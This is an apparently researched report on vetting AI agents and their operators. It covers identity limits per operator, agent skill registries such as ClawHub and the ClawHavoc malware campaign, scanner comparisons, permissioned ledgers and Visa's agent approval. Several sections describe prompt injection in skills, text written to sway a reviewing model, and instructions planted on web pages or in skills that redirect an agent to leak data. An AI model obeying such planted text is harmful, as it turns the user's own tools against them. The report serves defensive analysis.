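The proposal is also at an early stage. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. Drake's company, 1id.com, runs a trial registrar for all five tiers. The registrar still uses an older version of the chip proof and has tried the version described above on only four chips. More generally, Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

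### Limits per operator

Once a platform can recognise an operator, it can limit how many agents that operator brings. Suppose an attacker wants 1,000 agents to vote for its listings. If each verified operator may bring k agents and one false operator identity costs p, the attack costs (1,000/k) × p. The table uses the average phone prices above. For comparison, it also includes security tokens, assuming that each costs $50 and that the platform treats each one as a separate operator.

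| Evidence | No limit | Ten agents per operator | One agent per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK phone number | $0.10 | $10 | $100 |
| US phone number | $0.26 | $26 | $260 |
| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $493 | $4,930 |
| Security token | $50 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

Without a limit on agents per identity, even an expensive check barely slows an attacker with 1,000 agents, who has to pass it only once. A limit of ten agents per identity multiplies the attacker's cost by 100, but if an identity costs ten cents, the total is still only $10.

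An honest operator with ten or fewer agents pays once and isn't affected by the ten-agent limit. But a company that runs one agent for each of its 1,000 customers has to stay out or pose as 100 operators, as the attacker does. The platform owner can avoid this by limiting what each operator's agents do in total. For example, the company might get one vote and be allowed up to $10,000 in unpaid orders, however many agents it runs. It could allot $10 to each agent or $1,000 to each of ten busy ones, and either way sellers could lose at most $10,000 on its unpaid orders.

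Limits on individual agents don't cap a company's total commitments. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a registry that ties agents to a company and publishes what each may do, such as committing the company to at most $10,000. A trade above an agent's limit would fail. But if a company had 1,000 agents with that limit, and each seller checked only the agent it was dealing with, the company's commitments could reach $10 million. To enforce a cap on the total, someone has to know which agents share an operator and add up their commitments.

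Drake's registry would not supply this information. It omits operators' contact details by design and lets agents enrol without a human operator. An operator with 1,000 computers could hold 1,000 top-tier identities with nothing in the public record linking them. Chips can make identities scarce, but a platform that wants someone to answer for an agent needs a separate credential that identifies who is responsible.

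### What a verified identity leaves open

These checks don't show whether an agent is competent or its operator is honest. A fraudster with a genuine passport passes them, and so does a patient attacker. Drake's tiers rate the strength of the evidence, not the agent's behavior, and the Agent Name Service leaves each application to decide what a verified agent may do. The checks help mostly after something has gone wrong, by letting a platform keep the culprit from returning or a victim find someone to sue.

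The verified holder may also no longer control the agent. A chip stops a thief from copying its key, but malware on the same computer can still use the chip to sign. A valid signature doesn't show whether anyone has changed the model or the instructions behind the key. Hadfield and colleagues want identity systems to track how agents fork, clone and merge, which would at least show where an altered copy came from.

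Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises public services and businesses to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted. Some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where the service can't tell them from the customer, and many may present no credential at all. He therefore recommends combining credential checks with controls on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These controls reduce the risk even when a hijacked agent has valid credentials.

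### Objections about privacy and exclusion

A permanent identifier lets anyone who sees an agent on two platforms link the records. For example, a company's rivals could learn which suppliers its agent had approached. Drake acknowledges that the identifier can indirectly expose an operator or customer, and so keeps fingerprints and contact details out of public lookups.

Hadfield and colleagues offer a different reply, from a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere. A registry would tie each agent to a responsible person or company and give it a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. Other members could confirm that somebody answers for the agent without learning who, and could ask the registry to trace that party when necessary. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due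 legal process. The scheme hides the operator from other members, but not from the registry or anyone who breaks into it.

Unlinkable credentials can hide the operator from the registry too. The holder keeps the credential secret and sends each platform a mathematical proof that it is valid, along with a tag computed from the holder's secret and the platform's name. The tag stays the same on one platform, which exposes a second account there, but nobody can match it to the holder's tag on another platform, even with the issuer's help. Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures serve much the same purpose. But a victim can't trace a fraudster through the credential, and a cheat banned from one platform can still join another. That may be acceptable on a forum, where potential losses are small, but a payment network will probably want to know whom to pursue. Hadfield and colleagues similarly want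 stricter checks for riskier actions, and compare this to people needing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack the right evidence. Independent developers have raised similar worries about Google's identity checks for Android developers. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high price of fake accounts in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules, which also affect honest customers. An agent on a rented cloud server may have no physical chip, so it would qualify only for Drake's virtual tier. Buyers of second-hand computers could find that a previous owner's agent had used up the chip's only identity. The usual response is to offer a weaker form of identity, such as Drake's declared tier, which is free. How much this helps depends on whether marketplaces accept it.

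### Who controls the issuer

A platform that accepts an outside credential also depends on its issuer. In Drake's design, a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints and pass off software keys as chips. The central registry would catch a duplicate fingerprint but not a fictitious one, so a single corrupt registrar could create unlimited top-tier identities. Drake's remedies are audits and loss of accreditation. Platforms can also choose which registrars to trust, just as payment networks keep lists of approved agents.

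The design also requires a single registry for the whole world. The April version allowed several, but a chip could then get a new identity from any registry that didn't compare its records with the others. To limit the power this gives the single registry, the October version proposes a backup copy of the records, so that another organisation could take over, and prevents anyone, including the registry, from revoking an agent's identity. Platforms could still refuse the agent. This protects honest operators from being erased by the registry, but victims of a proven fraudster would have to persuade each platform separately to refuse the fraudster's agents.

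The contest over .agent, a proposed domain ending like .com or .org, is about the same kind of control. A group called the Agent Community applied to ICANN in August 2026 to run it. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) explains that the rules would require an identifiable party to take responsibility for the agents under each name. Anyone dealing with an agent could verify that this party exists, but its identity would stay private unless there was a real need to reveal it.

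Dyson, who advises the bid, also wants registrants to carry liability insurance, because she would trust an insurer with money at risk over a marketing firm. Insurance could stop an attacker whom a document check would miss, if insurers can tell good agents from bad. It would also add a cost that falls hardest on small operators and on newcomers with no track record.

The Agent Community is competing for the .agent top-level domain with twelve other applicants, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's Charleston Road Registry, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. Nemethi told Dyson that a commercial winner would probably control discovery, trust signals, registration policies and prices for agents' names. Dyson put the cost of the application alone at $500,000 or more. The Agent Community can't afford to win an auction, so it is relying on an ICANN process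 that gives priority to an applicant representing a genuine community.

The group reports nearly 30,000 members, but this is weak evidence of support because joining takes less than a minute. Signed endorsements from organisations such as Hugging Face and Replit are stronger evidence, and ICANN's evaluators verify such letters. Community control doesn't guarantee good rules. CircleID's *ICANN’s Community TLD Policy Faces Renewed Scrutiny as 2026 gTLD Round Advances* reports that the company BRS Media has urged ICANN to assess whether the community domains it approved in the 2012 round have served their communities.

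ICANN has not approved any of the bids, and *New gTLDs* (Guillon, 2026) lists the formal objection period as 17 November 2026 to 16 March 2027. Whoever wins, operators who dislike the registry's rules can use another domain unless platforms require a .agent name. If many platforms did, the registry's rules would in effect become entry rules for all of them.

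## Review before listing: app stores and agent skill registries

An operator with a verified identity can still publish dangerous software, so a platform owner has to examine the product itself to know whether it is safe. Review before listing does this once for every later user. It can even stop a whitewasher whom the owner can't identify, if they return under a new name with the same malware.

### From submission to listing

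A publisher first uploads the product with a description of what it does and what access it needs. Automated scanners search the files for known malware and for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs other software. A person or a language model then weighs the findings against the product's stated purpose, since a backup tool has a reason to read every file on a computer and a calculator doesn't. The store owner lists the product, with or without a warning, or refuses it. A refused publisher can usually change the product and try again.

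Apple reports that its App Store staff reviewed about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected about 1.9 million, or a quarter. The rejections include apps that crash or have misleading descriptions, so they don't measure how many attackers Apple stopped.

Skill registries list agent skills, a newer kind of product than apps. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. If the description seems relevant to the agent's current task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them.

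A skill can also depend on packages from several other software registries. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that installing one skill may therefore run several sets of install commands on the machine of a user who never read them.

### How ClawHavoc got into ClawHub

In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. The software security company Snyk (2026) found no security review of submitted skills. Yet an OpenClaw skill had the same access as its agent, which could include the user's files, passwords and messaging accounts.

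*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy CERT, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers published 386 more, 354 of them from one account called hightower6eu. The next day, the security firm Koi disclosed the campaign. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had audited the whole registry with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of those apparently came from a single campaign.

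Most of the 335 skills contained no malware themselves. Skills such as solana-wallet-tracker came with professional-looking documentation. Antiy CERT says it ran to 500 to 700 lines and suspects an AI wrote it. Under "Prerequisites", users found an instruction to install a helper program first. Windows users downloaded a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan, and opened it with a password given in the instructions. Mac users pasted in a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent the program for $500 to $1,000 a month.

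The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. Twenty-nine skills imitated ClawHub's name, including "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". Two skills outside the main campaign contained what looked like working code for searching Polymarket, a prediction market. Code around line 180 opened a backdoor whenever someone ran a search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

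Attackers could easily get a week-old account, and ClawHub didn't limit how much each account could upload. Antiy CERT traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them. With a limit of five new skills per account per week, the operator of the account hightower6eu would have needed 136 accounts to publish its 677 packages within a week. GitHub accounts are free, so the limit would have been more of a nuisance than a barrier, but few honest newcomers would probably have noticed it.

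Human review would have been hard to start then. Snyk found that daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. At 20 minutes per skill, reviewing them all would have required about two full-time reviewers at first and 21 three weeks later. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they could not review the submissions in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

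### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills run from 49 to 1,184, mostly because researchers looked on different days and counted different things.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 1 February | Every skill then on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 |
| Snyk | 5 February | Skills on ClawHub and another registry, with a person confirming each malicious one | 76 of 3,984 |
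| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi Security, update | 16 February | Findings from continued scans as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills | 824 |

Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 is eleven days older than Koi's 824 and is higher because it includes uploads that ClawHub had already deleted, so the sequence 341, 824, 1,184 does not show growth over time. Snyk scanned after ClawHub had begun removing the campaign's skills and counted only skills its staff had confirmed as malicious. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556.

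Snyk's headline refers to 1,467 malicious payloads, but in the body of the report that is the number of skills with any security flaw, including honest mistakes such as leaving a password in the instructions.

The share of malicious skills in early February was therefore about 2% or 12%, depending on the audit. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks.

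### The review ClawHub adopted

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report skills. According to Antiy CERT, ClawHub automatically hid a skill once three different users had reported it. This could remove malware within minutes of its discovery, but a publisher with three accounts could also use it to hide a competitor's skill.

By 9 February, ClawHub was also sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about seventy antivirus engines. OpenClaw explains the process in its announcement. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the files change. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that fingerprint, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise it uploads the archive. One of Google's Gemini models then reads the skill, starting with SKILL.md, and summarises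 what the skill actually does. ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It repeats the scans every day, because a skill can become dangerous after approval.

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) states that the 1,184 skills entered despite official vetting tools. But Antiy CERT and Snyk, who examined ClawHub at the time, describe a registry with virtually no security review, so ClawHavoc is better evidence about registries that barely review skills than about reviews that fail.

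Some later malicious skills did go through ClawHub's review. Of those Unit 42 found that were published in May 2026, one was labelled "Pass" and another "Review". OpenClaw defines "Pass" as no visible issue above low risk and advises users to also apply their own judgement. Li and colleagues mention a campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations during July before anyone disrupted it. One machine can account for many installations, so the number of victims may be much smaller.

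### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners, and a language model made the final decision. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared the scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills. The team came from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 that ClawHub judged malicious |
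|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, for known malware | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these had a flag from only one of the three. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned. Koc and colleagues found that, for any pair of scanners, the skills both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills either flagged.

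These percentages overstate the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags almost half the registry. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, their overlap would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. The disagreement is clearer between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flagged similar numbers of skills. Their overlap could have reached 85%, but it was 6.5%.

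No simple rule for combining the three scanners would have worked well. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have removed more than half the registry and still left 50 of the 206 skills it judged malicious. If it had blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would have left at least 192 of the 206.

ClawHub instead uses a language model to assess the scanners' findings together with the skill's origin and any earlier moderation. In 99.6% of cases the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. No scanner's findings supported 50 of the malicious verdicts, which were based on the skills' origin and moderation history.

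Koc and colleagues warn against treating the verdicts as the truth about each skill. People had confirmed some of the malicious cases, but the published labels all come from the automated review, and another model might separate clean from suspicious skills differently. The comparison in the table's last column is also partly circular, because the model was given VirusTotal's results before it reached its verdict. VirusTotal may look good at finding malicious skills only because the model relied on those results.

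The "malicious" verdict also covers skills that don't necessarily harm the person who installs them but that ClawHub doesn't want to distribute. One such skill openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The "suspicious" verdict is broader still. A genuine remote control for Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, received it because the skill also accepted commands through Telegram, a messaging app, without properly disclosing this.

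### Why instructions escape code scanners

Suppose a skill that summarises email contains the sentence "Send a copy of each summary to this address." This is a useful feature if the address belongs to the user, but theft if it belongs to the publisher. No antivirus engine has a signature for the sentence, and a publisher could word it in many other ways. The agent itself carries out the harmful action, using tools that the user gave it for other purposes.

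Antivirus software also can't scan a file that isn't in the package. In ClawHavoc, the skills included instructions for downloading the malware from elsewhere. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetch and run outside content each time an agent uses them. A reviewer may find nothing harmful in these skills because that content can change after the review.

A language model can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, but the comparison is often ambiguous. SkillSpector flagged 1,196 skills with a clean verdict and 996 with a suspicious one for possible data exfiltration, meaning that data might leave the user's machine. An attacker can also write text aimed at the reviewing model, hoping the model will follow it instead of judging it.

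Hossain and colleagues tested existing detection methods on malicious skills from ClawHub. Some methods missed up to 89% of the skills whose threat lay in their instructions or in how their parts worked together. That figure is the worst result on the team's own benchmark, not an average for ClawHub. All 76 skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious contained a malicious code pattern, and 91% also contained prompt injection. Attackers may seldom rely on text alone, or Snyk's methods may have missed those who do.

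Hossain and colleagues propose running a skill in a sandbox, an isolated computer where reviewers can record what the agent does. This can show that a suspicious instruction leads to real harm. In their tests, though, a skill reached the sandbox only if their language model and a marketplace scanner had both flagged it, so the sandbox could not catch anything that either had missed. They also ran the skills with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several years old. A current model might refuse instructions that GPT-3.5-turbo followed, or carry out ones that it couldn't. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox tests the most accurate signal but too expensive to run on every skill.

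### When most refusals hit honest publishers

When attackers are rare, even an accurate check refuses more honest publishers than malicious ones. Suppose publishers submit 100,000 skills, of which 0.3% are malicious, and the check catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones. It then catches 285 of the 300 malicious skills, misses 15, and refuses 1,994 honest ones. The 0.3% comes from ClawHub's verdicts on skills that were already public, and the share among new submissions may be quite different. The table therefore also includes a case with 12%, close to what Koi found in its first audit.

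| | 0.3% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught | 285 | 11,400 |
| Malicious skills missed | 15 | 600 |
| Honest skills refused | 1,994 | 1,760 |
| Share of refusals that hit honest publishers | 87% | 13% |

In the first case, seven of every eight refused publishers did nothing wrong, but the check still cuts the chance that a listed skill is malicious from 1 in 333 to about 1 in 6,500. During an attack like ClawHavoc, most of the publishers it refuses are attackers. A registry might reasonably block everything its scanner flags during such an attack, then go back to using the scanner only to choose which skills people should review.

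Human review of only the 2,279 refused skills, at 20 minutes each, would take 760 hours, compared with more than 33,000 hours for all 100,000 submissions. If the reviewers restored 90% of the honest skills and mistakenly restored 5% of the malicious ones, only 199 honest publishers would remain shut out, and 14 more malicious skills would be listed.

Snyk's results suggest that the 2% rate of false alarms isn't pessimistic. Snyk gave its most serious warnings to 534 skills, including the 76 it confirmed as malicious. A registry that blocked all 534 would have refused six others for each confirmed case, though some of those may have had flaws serious enough to justify refusal. Snyk reports that these detectors raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills of another registry. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also raise none on 100 skills about one time in twenty.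 Snyk had also tuned the detectors to avoid flagging popular skills, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would wrongly flag a newcomer's skills.

The 95% detection rate is harder to sustain. It applies to the malicious skills used in testing, but an attacker can keep rewriting a skill until it passes. Snyk's scanner is free and open source, and anyone can submit files to VirusTotal, so the attacker can do much of this before submitting the skill to ClawHub. Keeping some checks secret would make this harder, but honest publishers would then know less about what to fix.

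### Who pays for delay and unclear rules

Review delays hurt newcomers more than established publishers. If a review takes two weeks, an established publisher can usually keep distributing the previous version, while a newcomer has nothing to offer. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in less than a day, so the usual delay does little harm. The remaining 10% may include the unusual products that are hardest to judge, and Apple's figure doesn't measure how long their publishers wait.

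Automated review is much faster, but it doesn't make the standards clearer. Apple has long told developers that it will reject apps it considers over the line, and that it will know the line when it sees it. Flexible wording lets reviewers refuse a new kind of scam that no rule mentions, but also a new kind of honest product, whose developer can't find out whether it will be accepted without building it first. A large company may be able to ask someone at Apple, or can at least absorb the loss if the app is rejected.

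ClawHub gives publishers more help with passing review. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, which describes the rules as of November 2026, advises them to declare the permissions a skill needs, link to the source code and avoid disguised install commands. If the review blocks a version as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. Both honest publishers and attackers can use the results to find the line that caused the block.

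A registry that can issue warnings doesn't have to refuse honest publishers whose skills look suspicious. The 25,504 ClawHub skills rated suspicious stayed public, whereas a registry that could only accept or refuse would have had to exclude them or list them without a warning. But when 38% of skills are rated suspicious, users can't avoid them all and may start ignoring the warnings. Users who heed them will probably prefer publishers they already know, so a newcomer may lose more business from a warning than an established publisher would.

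ClawHub's use of background information could add to this. A model that counts a good history in an account's favor will be stricter with new accounts, whether they belong to attackers or honest newcomers. Koc and colleagues didn't measure this effect, and the Roku case shows that a known name doesn't guarantee a clean verdict.

### Directories run by AI companies and the MCP registry

ClawHub took any upload and added review later, but OpenAI had earlier reviewed ChatGPT plugins before listing them. The plugins, which ran from 2023 to April 2024, let the chatbot use outside services, and Li and colleagues note that each had to pass automated and human checks. Plugins were also easier to review than skills. A plugin ran on its provider's servers, and ChatGPT could request only the operations in a fixed list, which a reviewer could read in full. No such list limits a skill, so a reviewer has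 to guess what an agent might do after reading the skill.

The plugins attracted few developers or users. Li and colleagues attribute this to the plugins' limited capabilities and the programming skill they required, and don't mention review as a cause.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anyone can run an MCP server, and Li and colleagues point out that users typically install one straight from its source code, with no mandatory review. The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and checked only that a publisher controlled the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. It left code scanning to others. The ownership check makes it hard to impersonate a known company, but an attacker can still list a malicious server under their own domain.

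AI companies have been stricter about the directories inside their own products. OpenAI returned to review before listing in December 2025, when it opened submissions for apps in ChatGPT, and Anthropic also reviews the connectors in Claude's directory. Both companies have let at least some users connect an unlisted MCP server by entering its address. An honest developer who is refused a listing can therefore still reach customers, though far fewer, and an attacker can still reach a victim by persuading them to enter the address.

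Registries could also review products more closely when they request more access. In their sandbox tests, Hossain and colleagues traced almost all confirmed attacks to tools that write files, run commands or start other programs, and almost none to tools that only read. A registry could admit read-only skills after a quick scan and reserve human review for the rest, so many newcomers wouldn't have to wait for a reviewer. This works only if the agent's software stops a skill from using any tool it didn't declare. The current format lets a skill declare the tools it uses, but Li and colleagues find that the specification doesn't require any software to enforce the declaration.

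## Permissioned ledgers and lists of approved agents

A permissioned ledger is a shared transaction record that only approved parties may write to or validate. Ten banks can use one to record the payments between them when the record has no single owner and no bank wants a competitor to control it. Admitting a member is a bigger decision than approving a product is for a store owner, because a new member may gain a say over which transactions are accepted and who joins next.

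Card networks have begun to approve agents for online merchants in a similar way, except that one company does the approving.

### How Hyperledger Fabric admits a member

Hyperledger Fabric is open-source software for building permissioned ledgers. Its members are organisations, and each needs a certificate authority, which issues a certificate and a matching secret key to every administrator, machine and user. Other members can trust these certificates only once they recognise the authority that issued them. They do this through a membership service provider, which is a set of files. According to Hyperledger Fabric's *Membership Service Provider (MSP)*, the files list the certificate authorities an organisation accepts and the roles its people and machines may hold. The documentation compares a certificate authority to a credit card company, and the membership service provider to a shop's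 list of accepted cards.

To let an organisation in, the existing members add its membership files to the ledger's configuration. Until then, the ledger rejects every transaction from that organisation. After that, its rights depend on the ledger's policies. The defaults for a test network in Hyperledger Fabric's *Policies* separate the rights as follows:

| Right | Who can exercise it by default |
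|---|---|
| Read the ledger | An administrator, client or peer of any member |
| Submit a transaction | An administrator or client of any member |
| Endorse a transaction | Peers, with signatures needed from a majority of members |
| Admit an organisation | Administrators of a majority of members |

A peer is a member's computer that holds a copy of the ledger. It endorses a transaction by running the contract that governs it and signing the result. Separate ordering nodes then put the endorsed transactions in sequence. The organisations that run the ordering nodes control who may add another ordering node.

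On a ledger with ten members, a payment needs endorsements from six, so a dishonest member can't push a false payment through alone. But members can set a different rule for each contract. If a contract accepts a signature from either of two organisations, corrupting one of them is enough to approve a false payment.

An agent would normally take part as a client of its operator's organisation. The organisation can issue certificates to a thousand agents without asking the other members, but this does not increase its voting power because endorsements and admission votes are counted by organisation. A small operator could instead become a client of an existing member. It would avoid the admission vote but depend on a company that may be a competitor.

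A hijacked agent keeps its rights here too, so the peers will endorse any payment it was allowed to make. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ledger can preserve evidence of who authorised what, but can't show whether an agent reasoned correctly or relied on true information.

### Why fewer than a third may be faulty

The computers that validate a ledger have to agree on its contents even if some of them send false information. They can do this by voting only if an attacker can't create extra voters. A fixed list prevents this, because validators ignore votes from any key that isn't on the list, no matter how many keys an attacker generates.

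Agents on an approved list can still be dishonest. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many liars a group can tolerate, using the example of generals who must agree by messenger whether to attack. In one case, a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant tells the first that his own order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first can't tell which. He has to obey the order he received, in case the commander is loyal. The second lieutenant is in the same position, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

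Nine generals can't cope with three traitors because three generals can't cope with one. If nine could, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the part of three of the nine. In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors, so ten members can tolerate at most three.

Signatures change this result. If the commander signs his orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he sent both. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But this assumes that they can detect when a message is missing. On the internet, a message may just be late, so the limit of one third applies again, even with signatures.

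If three of a ledger's ten validators are faulty, an honest validator can't insist on more than seven votes, because the faulty three may never reply. If two conflicting payments each had seven votes, at least four validators would have voted for both, and at least one of those four would be honest. Honest validators don't vote for conflicting payments, so the ledger can't confirm both. With four faulty validators, the others can wait for only six votes. Two groups of six may have just two validators in common, both of them faulty, and the ledger could then confirm both payments.

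Hyperledger Fabric has tolerated crashed ordering nodes since version 1.4, but it could not tolerate malicious ones until version 3.0. The project still designates version 2.5 as its long-term release for production use, so networks that use it have to trust every organisation that runs an ordering node.

The limit also depends on the ten names on the list belonging to ten independent parties. If one company secretly controls four of them through subsidiaries, it can break the agreement without corrupting anyone else. With a member list, whoever checks the applicants, rather than the validators, therefore has to solve Douceur's problem of detecting when one party holds several identities.

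### Stake or computation instead of a list

A permissionless ledger such as Bitcoin lets anyone validate under as many names as they like. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) points out that the classical results can't apply directly, because they assume a limit on the number of faulty participants, and a permissionless ledger may have no such limit. Instead, a participant's influence in Bitcoin depends on computing power. In many newer systems it depends on stake, which is cryptocurrency the participant has locked up as a deposit. Someone with 5% of the stake has 5% of the influence, however many names they use.

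The one-third limit then applies to stake rather than to members. If honest participants have locked up $200 million, an attacker reaches a third of the total by adding $100 million. A rich attacker can buy that share, whereas on a permissioned ledger it would have to deceive or corrupt members. An honest newcomer needs nobody's approval, but has little influence without a lot of money.

In *Permissionless Consensus*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) disagree with people who argue that stake is also a form of permission because newcomers have to get it from existing owners. They think it is about as far-fetched for a newcomer to be unable to buy enough currency on an exchange as to be unable to buy enough specialised computers to mine Bitcoin.

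They also prove that a ledger can do less when it doesn't know who is taking part. If participants may leave without notice and messages may be delayed unpredictably, no protocol can reach agreement reliably, even when everybody is honest. A validator that hears nothing from half the others can't tell whether they have left or the network is slow. Even when the maximum delay is known, such a ledger can't safely confirm transactions as fast as messages arrive. It can do so if it knows which validators are active, and a member list is one way to know.

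### What a Visa-approved agent can prove

Online merchants face a simpler problem than validators because each can decide on its own whether to serve an agent. Many merchants block automated visitors to stop fraud and scraping, and may also turn away agents acting for paying customers. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish these agents from malicious bots. According to the protocol, a merchant needs to know whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific, authenticated user, and whether that user told it to make this purchase (Visa, 2025).

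Visa approves an agent through its Visa Intelligent Commerce programme and gives it cryptographic credentials. The agent then signs each request it sends to a merchant. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the merchant uses the details of the request to reconstruct the text the agent should have signed, then tests the signature against the agent's public key. The test fails if anyone altered the request on the way or signed it with a different key.

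Lopez (2026), in *AI Agent Registry*, lists three things that an agent sends: confirmation that Visa trusts it, a link to the person it represents, and payment details in the form of a token, a substitute for the card number. Each request is valid only for one merchant and a short time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere or later. (Lopez was writing on the blog of a competing registry, but his description of the mechanism fits Visa's.)

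A merchant that completes these checks has good evidence about where the request came from, but much weaker evidence about whether the shopper wanted the item. An approved agent can produce the same valid signature after misunderstanding its user or following an instruction planted on a web page.

Visa's approval criteria are harder to find than the technical details. At the launch, Visa's Birwadker said only that approved agents meet "our standards for trust and reliability". VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that he did not give the criteria or mention whether Visa charges a fee. The developer guide explains exactly how to sign a request but doesn't give the criteria either, so a start-up can't learn from it what it would have to spend or disclose to get a key that merchants accept.

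By late October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Lopez reports that an open registry on the Ethereum blockchain took in more than 24,000 agents within days of its launch. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one Visa partner may serve millions of shoppers and many of the registry's entries may be idle. Still, Visa has few enough partners to examine each one individually.

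Merchants and their payment providers are still testing how to recognise these agents. In Europe, more than 40 banks joined an earlier phase of Visa's Agentic Ready programme, and more than 85 companies have since joined the phase for merchants and payment providers, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). A similar phase in Asia and the Pacific began in November with over 50 partners, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026). Most of the named participants are banks and payment companies, which will probably make the technical choices for the small shops they serve.

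### Other ways to recognise or accept an agent

Mastercard also wants agents to pay with tokens. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that each token would stand for the card the consumer chose, so the consumer would keep that card's rewards. A token can show a merchant that a real card is behind a purchase, but the merchant still needs other evidence of who built the agent and what the consumer asked for.

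Visa wrote its guide for web infrastructure firms as well as merchants. Firms such as Akamai, which joined Visa's scheme in December 2025, handle traffic for many websites and can filter out bots before they reach a shop. Such a firm can keep a list of agents' public keys and check signatures for all its customers. This suits small shops that have nobody to write the code for checking signatures. But if the firm leaves an honest agent off the list, the agent may lose access to thousands of shops at once.

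A refused agent may pose as an ordinary customer. Loosemore noted that a service can't tell some agents from the customers whose browsers they work in. A list that is too strict could leave merchants knowing less about their visitors by giving honest operators a reason to hide their agents. A developer left out of OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory has less reason to hide, because at least some users can still connect its service themselves.

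Some sellers do not need a list of approved agents. Under x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created in 2025, an agent requests a web page or data and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually pegged to the dollar. The server releases the page or data once a third party confirms the payment. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) describes this process, which takes seconds and requires no account. Coinbase reported more than 160 million payments by agents in June 2026 on Base, its network.

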